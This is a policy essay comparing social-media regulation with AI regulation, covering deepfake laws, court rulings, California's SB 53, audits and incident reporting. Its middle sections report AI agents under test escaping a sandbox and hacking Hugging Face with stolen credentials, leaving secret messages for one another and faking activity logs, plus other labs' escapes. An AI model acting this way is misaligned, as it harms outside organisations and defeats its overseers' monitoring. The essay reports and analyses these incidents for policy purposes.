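Suppose a teenager uploads a classmate's photo to an AI tool and asks it to undress her. If the model refuses, the picture never exists, and the classmate doesn't have to find or report it.

A model's developer largely decides whether it refuses a request. Early this year, a new feature in Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI has built into X, let people edit photos of others. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, or more than 11,000 an hour, and that 23,000 of them appeared to show children, SpaceDaily reported.

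On January 9, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). Five days later, it announced that it had stopped all users from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*). Moderators removing images one at a time could hardly have kept up, but xAI imposed these limits only after a public outcry.

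A refusal by one company doesn't stop someone from using another tool. Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) reports that people had downloaded "nudify" apps, which exist to make fake nude pictures, 483 million times by April.

Minnesota therefore banned the tools. Its law, which took effect on August 1, prohibits developers and website operators from letting users create realistic pictures that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts free speech. A trial judge refused to block it, but on October 2 a federal appeals court put it on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The court gave no reasons in its one-sentence order, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses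 Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*, so the order reveals little about whether such a ban can survive. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, dislikes both the apps and Musk but thinks Minnesota's law is far too broad.

If the teenager gets his picture and posts it, the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) applies. The act makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to knowingly publish a sexual deepfake of a minor to humiliate or harass the minor or for sexual gratification. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person did not consent and that the publication caused harm or was meant to, and the maximum sentence is two years. In both cases, the picture must look real to a reasonable person.

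The first person sentenced under the Take It Down Act received 15 years, Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. His crimes involved real images and threats of violence as well as deepfakes, so his sentence is a poor guide to the punishment for deepfakes alone.

The classmate, or someone acting for her, can also ask the platform to remove the picture by sending a signed request that identifies it and states that she did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to take it down and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies." The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, began enforcing this duty on May 19, 2026, and platforms can face penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to its guidance for businesses (FTC, 2026). National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) reports that the agency soon sent warning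 letters to several platforms.

The 48 hours start when she requests removal, so the picture may already have gone around the school by the time she sees it. A second version made from the same photo is not an identical copy, so she would have to report it too. The removal duty mostly covers services whose main purpose is hosting users' posts. X clearly qualifies, but a chatbot that shows the picture only to the person who asked for it probably doesn't. A nudify site might, because the act also covers services that regularly make such pictures available. According to the National Law Review article, an ordinary swimsuit photo would probably not count as intimate, which would leave out many of the bikini pictures that Grok made.

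The removal duty may or may not cover deepfakes. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the criminal provisions name them separately, while the removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions." But the act defines a deepfake as a kind of intimate visual depiction, so the duty seems to cover them, and an FTC notice in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) also treats them as covered.

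Critics worry more that platforms will remove too much. The act protects platforms from liability when they take down a lawful picture in good faith, gives the person who posted it no right of appeal, and sets no penalty for false requests. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship." That seems exaggerated for a rule about sexual images, but a right of appeal would have been an easy way to reduce the danger.

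### Does content regulation break bipartisan agreement?

Michael Frank makes the political objection in a 2023 essay for CSIS, warning that content regulation would probably "shatter any bipartisan consensus on AI policy." He notes that by 2018, 64 percent of Republicans thought platforms favored liberal views.

The dispute over political bias has followed his prediction closely. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and conservatives accused the company of building its politics into the product. Appel compares this complaint with earlier ones about Facebook and Twitter, but finds more evidence for the one about AI. A 2021 report found no sign that platforms discriminated against conservatives, while several studies have found that ChatGPT and similar models lean left. The size of the lean is uncertain, because a model's answers to political questions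 can change with how the questions are worded.

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology to avoid. Vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing the instructions and specifications behind a model, which is close to the transparency Appel recommends. The order sets conditions for government purchases and does not regulate the chatbots companies sell to the public.

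The argument then spread to laws that were not about speech. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump complained that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which covers areas such as jobs and housing, might force AI models to produce false results. This is the best evidence for Frank's warning, because a dispute over what chatbots say weakened support for a different kind of rule.

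Sexual deepfakes are evidence against Frank's warning. The TAKE IT DOWN Act regulates content, and it passed both chambers with near-unanimous support, according to AI Law Wiki's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Its lead sponsor was Ted Cruz, who has opposed many other AI rules. In Minnesota, only one legislator voted against the state's nudification ban. Frank's warning should be narrower, because Republicans and Democrats can agree to ban content when the victim is identifiable and nobody defends the content as a political opinion.

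### Election deepfakes: the forecast and the evidence

Election deepfakes fall between the two, because they have identifiable victims but are also political speech. Some senators feared election manipulation in 2023, and in January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation, including AI-generated content, as the most severe global risk of the next two years.

Studies of the 2024 elections found much less AI disinformation than people had feared. Sam Stockwell and colleagues at Britain's Alan Turing Institute identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. They found no evidence that these had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined 78 cases from around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election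 Deepfakes* (2024). Half of the cases involved no intent to deceive. For the other half, they argued that people could have made similar material cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, and researchers can count only the fakes that somebody notices. Still, three different methods led to the same conclusion. Voters also often recognize when a video is AI-generated. During this year's mayoral race in Los Angeles, supporters of Spencer Pratt made popular AI videos of him as Batman and as a Jedi, according to National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026).

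Hause Lin and colleagues reported a more worrying result in *Nature* in 2025. In their experiments, private conversations with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found shifts of about ten points. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which many voters would not do. But the conversations involved no fake video, so a rule requiring platforms to remove deepfakes would not affect them.

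States had meanwhile legislated for the forecast, and courts have rejected several of the laws:

- **California, posts.** One law banned people from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI content about elections and let almost anyone who received it sue. In U.S. District Court, E.D. California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a judge struck it down for discriminating by content, viewpoint and speaker.
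- **California, platforms.** Another law required large platforms to remove political deepfakes that users reported near an election. The same judge struck it down that August, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He held that Section 230 overrode it, and that ruling is on appeal.
- **Hawaii.** In January 2026 a judge permanently blocked a law against recklessly distributing deceptive media about candidates, as Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says* (2026) reports.
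- **Montana.** In September a judge ruled for a political committee accused of breaking the state's bipartisan deepfake law, though only the plaintiffs benefit, according to Hansen, in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

Narrower rules have a better chance. California still requires political committees to label AI-generated ads. Arizona requires a disclosure on deceptive deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before an election and exempts satire. Its fines are small, at $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day after that. Someone who ignored the rule for all 90 days would owe $2,025.

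Montana's law had support from both parties, so partisan conflict does not explain its failure. Legislators acted early, in line with the lesson from social media, but the flood of election fakes had not arrived and the laws could not survive in court. So far, the mass harm from deepfakes has come from sexual content.

### First Amendment limits

Laws against publishing sexual images without consent have done much better in court. The Congressional Research Service counts six state high courts that have upheld them, mostly under the strictest test, which requires the government to use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Those laws generally required proof that the defendant acted knowingly, and made exceptions for matters of public concern. The federal crime resembles them, but the state laws include nothing like the federal duty to remove images within 48 hours.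 Minnesota's ban on tools goes further still, because it applies even if nobody publishes the picture.

Rules about political balance face a higher barrier. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but a majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts under its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to produce the mix of views it prefers. The Court did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to what users do. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the protection would weaken as AI took over decisions that people used to make.

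A federal judge in California, Edward Davila, took up the first of those questions on August 5, 2026, in *Meta v. Bonta*. Meta, TikTok and Google wanted to block parts of a state law that restricts personalized feeds for minors unless a parent consents. According to PPC Land, Davila used the companies' own engineering statements to divide a feed into two stages. In the first, the company removes material that breaks its community rules. He found this stage expressive because people wrote those rules and they reflect moral judgments. In the second, software predicts how likely each user is to like, comment on or finish watching each remaining item, and ranks the items accordingly. Davila held that this ranking conveys no message of the company's own. He called it "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests," as quoted by EPIC (2026), which had filed a brief supporting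 California.

The ruling was preliminary and the companies have appealed. If Davila's distinction survives the appeal, it could apply to chatbots too. A developer's written rules about what its model should refuse or how it should discuss abortion look much like community standards, so a state that tried to change them for political reasons would probably lose in court. That may be one reason Trump's order on "woke" AI used the government's power as a customer.

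Training a model to give whatever answer users rate highest looks more like ranking a feed. On that reasoning, a state could more easily limit training that rewards flattery than forbid chatbots to express opinions to minors, as New York has done. The parallel is imperfect because a feed ranks existing posts, while a chatbot writes something new. Davila also emphasized that minors could still search for any video they wanted, but they couldn't search for an answer that a chatbot was banned from writing.

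According to a law-firm analysis published on Mondaq, the more original a model's output is, the more its company risks losing the protection of both Section 230 and the First Amendment. The point about Section 230 is sound, but the one about the First Amendment doesn't follow from Davila's reasoning. He denied protection to the feeds because the companies were adding no message of their own. An original answer from a chatbot does contain a message, though courts still have to decide whose it is.

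## Which AI risks do rules modelled on social media miss, and which lessons carry over?

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught government officials at Harvard how to use history, advised listing the similarities and then the differences between a past case and the present one before relying on an analogy. The same test can be applied to the comparison between social media and AI. One of the book's examples is the swine flu scare of 1976, when American officials remembered the pandemic of 1918 and vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.

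AI resembles social media mostly in how companies make money from their users, and differs mostly in what frontier models can do and whom they can affect.

### Five likenesses

In a 2024 essay on Schneier on Security, *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made*, security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders named five attributes through which social media harmed society and which they also saw in AI: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. The list is useful, though some of the parallels have held up better than others.

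Chatbot advertising was largely a forecast when Schneier and Sanders wrote. They expected AI companies to face pressure to put ads in conversations, where users can't easily tell whether a chatbot recommends a product because it is good or because somebody paid. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, writes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that OpenAI now shows ads to some ChatGPT users.

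Surveillance is the risk most similar between social media and AI, and it may be worse with AI. A social media platform has to guess from someone's clicks that she owns a dog, as Belli points out, but people tell a chatbot about their illnesses and secrets directly. The United States still has no general federal privacy law to limit what companies do with either kind of information.

Lock-in affects AI users too, but people stay on a social media platform because their friends are there, while they stay with an AI assistant because it has learned about them and sometimes because they are fond of it. In 2025 OpenAI temporarily brought back a retired model after some users said they felt betrayed by its replacement's tone. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, propose that people should be able to transfer what one assistant has learned about them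 to another company's. This might work better for AI than for social media, because one person can switch assistants without persuading everyone else to switch too.

Virality is the weakest of the five. A chatbot answers one person at a time, and AI-written text that spreads widely usually does so on a platform. The essay's example, a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT, shows AI making social media worse.

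The evidence on monopoly in AI is mixed. A few companies build the most capable models, and Google and Meta are powerful in both AI and social media, but anyone can download many other models for free. Schneier and Sanders call antitrust law the government's biggest leverage over technology companies. More competition might well make companies treat their users better, but it could also give more developers dangerous capabilities and a reason to rush their tests.

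All five attributes describe how a company treats its customers and competitors. Schneier and Sanders recognized that AI would affect more of life than social media had, including how people write laws and diagnose diseases. But nobody could have used their list to predict what happened at OpenAI this summer.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and five differences

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to an isolated environment, according to OpenAI (2026). The models found a way onto the internet, worked out that the AI company Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant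 to release.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. The only customer content they found that the models had opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests.

The first difference is that the harm came before any public release. A social media platform can hardly hurt people until it has users, so platform rules generally start to apply when a company offers its service to the public, and chatbot rules mostly do the same. But a frontier model can attack someone before its developer has decided whether to sell it.

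Hugging Face also wasn't using the product that harmed it. Age checks, parental controls and warnings protect only a product's users. Social media platforms have hurt outsiders too. United Nations investigators found in 2018 that Facebook had played a role in spreading hatred against the Rohingya, and mob violence can hurt people who have no account. But most of the remedies that legislators have since borrowed from social media were written for teenage users.

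The third difference is speed. Social media's effects on teenagers built up over years, which left time for research, lawsuits and several failed bills. The activity inside Hugging Face's systems lasted about two and a half days. It did limited damage, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot," so some AI dangers do come with a warning, but an engineered virus might not. A teenager's suicide is just as irreversible as a death in a pandemic, but a legislature can learn from it before many more people die. It might not have time to do that in a pandemic.

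Thieves can also steal a frontier model by copying its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns a request into an answer. They can then run the model in private and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. The nearest equivalent on social media is a leak of personal data, which can do lasting harm to the people concerned but does not give the thief a working copy of the platform.

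Finally, AI agents can cause harm through actions as well as speech. The models that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials to get into its servers, and removing a post could not have undone that. This difference may help legislators, because breaking into a computer isn't speech. Rules against it should be easier to defend in court than the election deepfake laws that judges have struck down.

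### The "analogy trap"

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that the problem extends well beyond comparisons with social media. Policymakers compare AI to a product, a platform, infrastructure or a general-purpose technology like electricity, and the different rules that follow from each comparison overlap and sometimes conflict. The paper calls this habit of fitting AI into inherited categories an "analogy trap."

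On this account, comparing AI to platforms encourages rights for individuals, such as a right to an explanation or an appeal. Those rights do little about damage to public debate as a whole, or about the power an AI system gives its owner. Comparing AI to infrastructure leads to safety tests and incident reports, as in nuclear power and aviation, but assumes that regulators can specify the dangers in advance. The paper also cites research finding that regulators concentrate on the later stages of an AI system's life, after developers have made the main design choices.

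Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would instead treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and limit their power with checks and balances. They do not claim that AI is conscious or should count as a legal person.

The paper's criticism is stronger than its alternative. California specified the dangers in advance, and its list missed the Hugging Face intrusion. But treating AI as a fourth actor subject to checks and balances is also an analogy, with constitutional government, and it could blur who is responsible. The models picked their target in July, but OpenAI switched off the filters and built the environment that failed to contain them. The paper concedes that policymakers often borrow successfully from existing frameworks. They can do so here if they take one remedy at a time and check it against the differences between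 social media and AI.

### Three laws and three cases

The table applies three existing laws to three cases, as if the laws had all been in force at the time. Adam's Law is California's 2026 law on companion chatbots, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act is the federal law on removing sexual images. SB 53, California's law on frontier models, took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 mainly addresses "catastrophic risk." The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

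| Case | Adam's Law | TAKE IT DOWN Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a teenager's self-harm | In advance: yearly risk assessment and an outside child-safety audit. During the conversation: crisis protocol and, in some cases, a notice to parents | Nothing | Almost certainly nothing |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Nothing aimed at this danger | Nothing | In advance: a published plan for detecting and limiting the capability. By release: a summary of the risk assessment. After mass harm: a report within 15 days, or 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger |
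| An OpenAI system under test breaks into Hugging Face | Nothing | Nothing | In advance: a published plan covering risks from internal use. Usually every three months: a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks. Afterward: no incident report, according to the state |

Adam's Law fits the first case well. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) describes its notice to parents, which applies in certain cases when a child threatens self-harm, while somebody can still step in. The audits come even earlier, and Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* calls California the first state to require them. SB 53 covers a "loss of control" that kills one person, but that term would be hard to apply to a chatbot giving terrible advice in an ordinary conversation.

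The removal law does not help in any of the three cases, partly because it covers only intimate images. A broader law would help little, because an attacker who has read instructions for a weapon can still use them after they are taken down, and in the other two cases there may be nothing online to remove.

SB 53's rules on biological weapons apply mostly before an attack, as they should. But the law excludes information that is available elsewhere in a substantially similar form, and its reporting duty begins only after a "critical safety incident," which in this case means that the harm has begun. CalMatters (2025) described the 24-hour deadline as applying when a company believes a risk poses an imminent threat of death or injury, but the statute also requires such an incident. A company that caught a customer getting serious help with a virus he had not yet released would not have to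 report it under SB 53.

SB 53 has the same gap for model theft. Developers must describe how they secure the weights of unreleased models, but they have to report a stolen model only if the theft results in death or injury. By contrast, California already requires companies to disclose when hackers take people's personal data.

### Why the intrusion did not count

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. Jonathan Snow, an official there, told legislators on August 10 that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. The intrusion injured nobody, and nothing made public suggests damage near $1 billion.

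The only other possible ground for requiring a report was deception. SB 53 counts it as an incident if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but only outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior." KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

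The statute is less clear than that. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Snow may still have been right, because the state would have had to show that this raised the risk of catastrophe, but there was a reasonable argument for demanding a report.

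California instead turned to laws that aren't specific to AI. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. New Mexico had won a public nuisance ruling against Meta in August. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Public nuisance law, which states have used against a social media platform, may therefore also cover at least one frontier capability risk.

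Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 incidents public. No court has tested this allegation, and the figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, but a problem shared by every major laboratory is a reason to want reports of such incidents from all of them.

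### Self-regulation and outside audits

Belli thinks the main lesson of social media is that outsiders need a legal right to check what companies say about safety. In the late 2010s, platforms began to give researchers access to internal data, but American law did not require them to continue. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political ads in 2021. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023 and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring Facebook and Instagram, in 2024.

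Belli sees AI companies in the same position. He writes that under both SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, a company largely chooses how to test its models, decides what counts as harmful and publishes its own safety framework. He contrasts this with European food law, which defines what "safe" means and has national authorities take samples.

Regulators can't copy the food model yet, because there is no agreed laboratory test for whether a frontier model is safe. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the case for starting with the companies: they have much of the technical expertise, and a government that fixes the rules too soon may be stuck with bad ones. SB 53 therefore lets developers design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence and allows the state to check it.

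Checks on compliance have been weak so far. A year ago ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from Carson's advocacy group, warned that the law offered no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that questioned Snow, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. KQED also reports that, according to the latest safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped voluntary promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers.

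Distrust of self-regulation applies even more strongly to frontier models, because outsiders can see less. On social media, researchers could at least collect public posts to study what a platform's algorithm promoted. Only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, and only the company can see what a model does while it is still being tested.

An audit would also have to cover the company's own systems and how staff respond to warnings, not only the model. Testing the July prototype for dangerous skills would have shown that it could hack, which OpenAI already knew and was trying to measure, but the failures were in containment and monitoring.

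California has now regulated AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire them. Governor Newsom signed two laws in September that create a register of AI auditors and an optional state credential. The laws bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, said industry could not simply "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. California requires companies that make companion chatbots to pay for an outside audit, but not companies that train models capable of breaking into other companies. Illinois this year became the first state to require outside safety auditors for AI, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish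 safety pact* (2026).

### What outside evaluators can see

The investigation of the July intrusion shows what outside researchers can miss when a company grants access voluntarily. OpenAI let two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and much of what the public knows about how the agents behaved comes from their report. But OpenAI limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said the report was good but left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it."

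Meta's 2020 election experiment likewise depended on the company's cooperation. Evaluators also have reason to be tactful if they want to be invited back. METR's Rif Saurous told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In November, an expert panel convened by Newsom suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

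Europe's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to platform data. Belli, who helped put that right into practice, presents it as the better approach, but it would need changes before it could apply to frontier models. Hundreds of academics can study political ads without making the ads more dangerous, but each additional person with access to a model's weights makes theft more likely, and a paper explaining how a model helped design a virus might help someone else design one. Giving a small number of vetted evaluators deep access would be safer than giving all researchers a general right. Fewer people could then check the evaluators' work, so a regulator would need to see their full reports even when the public gets a redacted version.

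### Whistleblowers

Much of what the public knows about Meta's internal research came from Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, or from documents that plaintiffs obtained in court. Whistleblowers may matter even more at frontier AI developers. A bullied teenager knows that something has gone wrong, but if an AI agent escapes during a test and harms nobody, only employees will know.

SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. According to a 2025 CalMatters article, it covers employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on weaker general laws. A company that retaliates faces a penalty of $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of the act. A $10,000 penalty is negligible for the companies subject to SB 53's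 strictest duties, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Legislators cut whistleblower protection for outside evaluation groups from SB 53 at the last minute, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. A developer can therefore use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from going to a regulator or the public, even when the evaluator believes many people are in immediate danger. This makes audits less valuable, since an auditor who finds a danger may be unable to tell anyone who could act. Newsom's panel recommended extending protection to contractors and former employees. If legislators adopt that, they should make sure "contractors" includes unpaid evaluators.

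### Reporting incidents that could have been worse

Incident reporting has the least precedent in social media, where companies had no general duty to tell the government when their products hurt someone. Without such a duty, the public may learn about harm only through lawsuits. Meta's experiment on quitting Facebook came to light only through a lawsuit, and if Bonta's figures are right, Californians learned of dozens of OpenAI's incidents the same way.

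In July, Anthropic said its models had escaped test environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. Meta later disclosed unauthorized access by its own systems. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

OpenAI now wants California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would also strengthen protections against models that get around a developer's own security. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor that Newsom vetoed. Engadget mistakenly reported that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 that year and called the new proposal a reversal.

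The first proposal's weakness is that it fits the Hugging Face intrusion almost exactly. A monitoring rule limited to confidential information could miss an agent that damaged a water system without reading any files, or one that only disabled its developer's monitoring. Legislators who wrote that rule would be relying too heavily on the July intrusion, much as others have relied too heavily on social media.

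Newsom's panel recommended a wider reporting duty that would cover more kinds of incident and set a 48-hour deadline for critical ones. The wider scope matters more than the shorter deadline, because under the present definition OpenAI would have had nothing to report whether the deadline was 48 hours or 15 days. A better definition would include escapes, thefts of weights and attempts to deceive monitors, even if no one is hurt. The state would then receive many reports of minor failures and would need staff who could identify the near-disasters among them. California's legislators can introduce bills on this when they return to Sacramento on December 7.

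## Has the comparison drawn lawmakers away from frontier risks?

Rules borrowed from social media would have done nothing about the Hugging Face intrusion, but they do not necessarily distract lawmakers from frontier risks, because a legislature can regulate both companion chatbots and frontier models. Lawmakers have overlearned the social media lesson only if they would have done more about frontier capability risks without it.

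The claim that the comparison has drawn lawmakers away from frontier risks is mainly an inference from the kinds of laws that have passed. Some writing is consistent with it. Ruth Appel treated extreme risks as distant when she compared chatbots with platforms, and the Center for AI Policy left out biological weapons when it wrote about social media. But neither example shows that any bill on frontier risks failed because legislators were thinking about social media.

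### Counting the laws

States have passed far more laws on chatbots and deepfakes than on frontier models. The Center on Technology Policy at New York University found that 14 of the 109 AI laws states enacted in the first half of 2026 regulate companion chatbots. No state adopted a full frontier safety law in those six months, though Scott Babwah Brennen, the center's director, noted that Illinois was about to. Connecticut copied only the whistleblower protection for developers' employees from the California and New York frontier laws, leaving out risk assessments and incident reports.

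Deepfakes were the most common subject the year before, in 2025. MultiState, a company that tracks legislation, counts 144 AI laws from that year in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 covered only the government's own use of AI, and 27 imposed no requirements. The other 28 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI, and two of those were frontier laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

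New York University publishes its full count each December, so the total for 2026 will rise. Since July, Illinois has enacted its frontier safety law, and California and New York have each enacted another law on chatbots and children. That brings this year's totals to one frontier safety law and at least 16 chatbot laws.

The university counted 159 AI laws in 2025, 15 more than MultiState. Definitions explain some of the differences between such lists. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) includes laws on self-driving cars, facial recognition and budget items, and treats New York's paired bills as one law. The university counts data center laws separately. Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) counts 276 laws for 2023 to 2025, based on MultiState's data and another public list. These include 82 on deepfakes, 43 on budgets and 10 on chatbots.

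Trackers of AI legislation can also interpret the same law differently. Engine, a group that represents startups, reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that Connecticut now regulates frontier developers, but the state only bars them from punishing whistleblowers. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) criticize the label "AI legislation" as too imprecise. They sort AI harms into six groups, including disinformation, security threats and psychological harm.

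The ratio of companion chatbot laws to frontier laws is a better test of the charge than the totals, and it changed suddenly. In 2025 two states, California and New York, passed companion chatbot laws, and the same two passed frontier laws. In 2026 the ratio has been at least 16 to 1. Senators had been citing social media since 2023, so the comparison alone is a poor explanation for a gap that opened three years later.

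Counting laws also exaggerates how much lawmakers have neglected frontier risk. Each state needs its own deepfake law so that its prosecutors can bring charges, but very few companies train frontier models, and one large state's disclosure rule can reach all of them. Illinois lawmakers estimated that their state, California and New York make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). If a fourth state copied SB 53, its law would add little unless it required more.

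### Public concern and lobbying

Legislators may simply be following their voters. Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote SB 53, said on the podcast *Scaling Laws* that AI does not resonate with people in his district as much as housing or some health care issues do (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025).

Voters do support frontier rules when pollsters describe them. In a January poll obtained by Deseret News (2026), more than 90 percent of Utah voters supported every part of Doug Fiefia's frontier bill, HB 286, though two groups that campaign for such laws commissioned the poll. Wiener cited support of close to 80 percent for his vetoed bill, SB 1047. Kevin Frazier, one of the podcast's hosts, compared polls on AI to asking people whether quasars will end the world, which he said sounds scary even though nobody knows the answer.

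People who agree with a pollster also won't necessarily put pressure on a legislator. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British research group, reported a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various AI harms. On its 100-point index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. Harm to relationships scored only 38, although the trial did not ask specifically about children and chatbots. The result may not apply to the United States, but it suggests that extinction would be hard to campaign on even without the comparison to social media.

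Chatbot laws also have the advantage that parents who have lost a child can tell a legislature what happened, while nobody can yet give such testimony about a pandemic started with a model's help. The first of the parents' lawsuits date from 2024 and 2025, shortly before the surge in state laws.

Lobbying has had a more visible effect on what frontier laws require. SB 1047 would have made developers liable if they skipped safety testing and disaster followed. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, Wiener concluded that liability "didn't fly" and wrote SB 53 as a transparency law. He began with its two least controversial pieces, a public computing cluster and whistleblower protection, and added the disclosure rules only after experts convened by Newsom recommended them.

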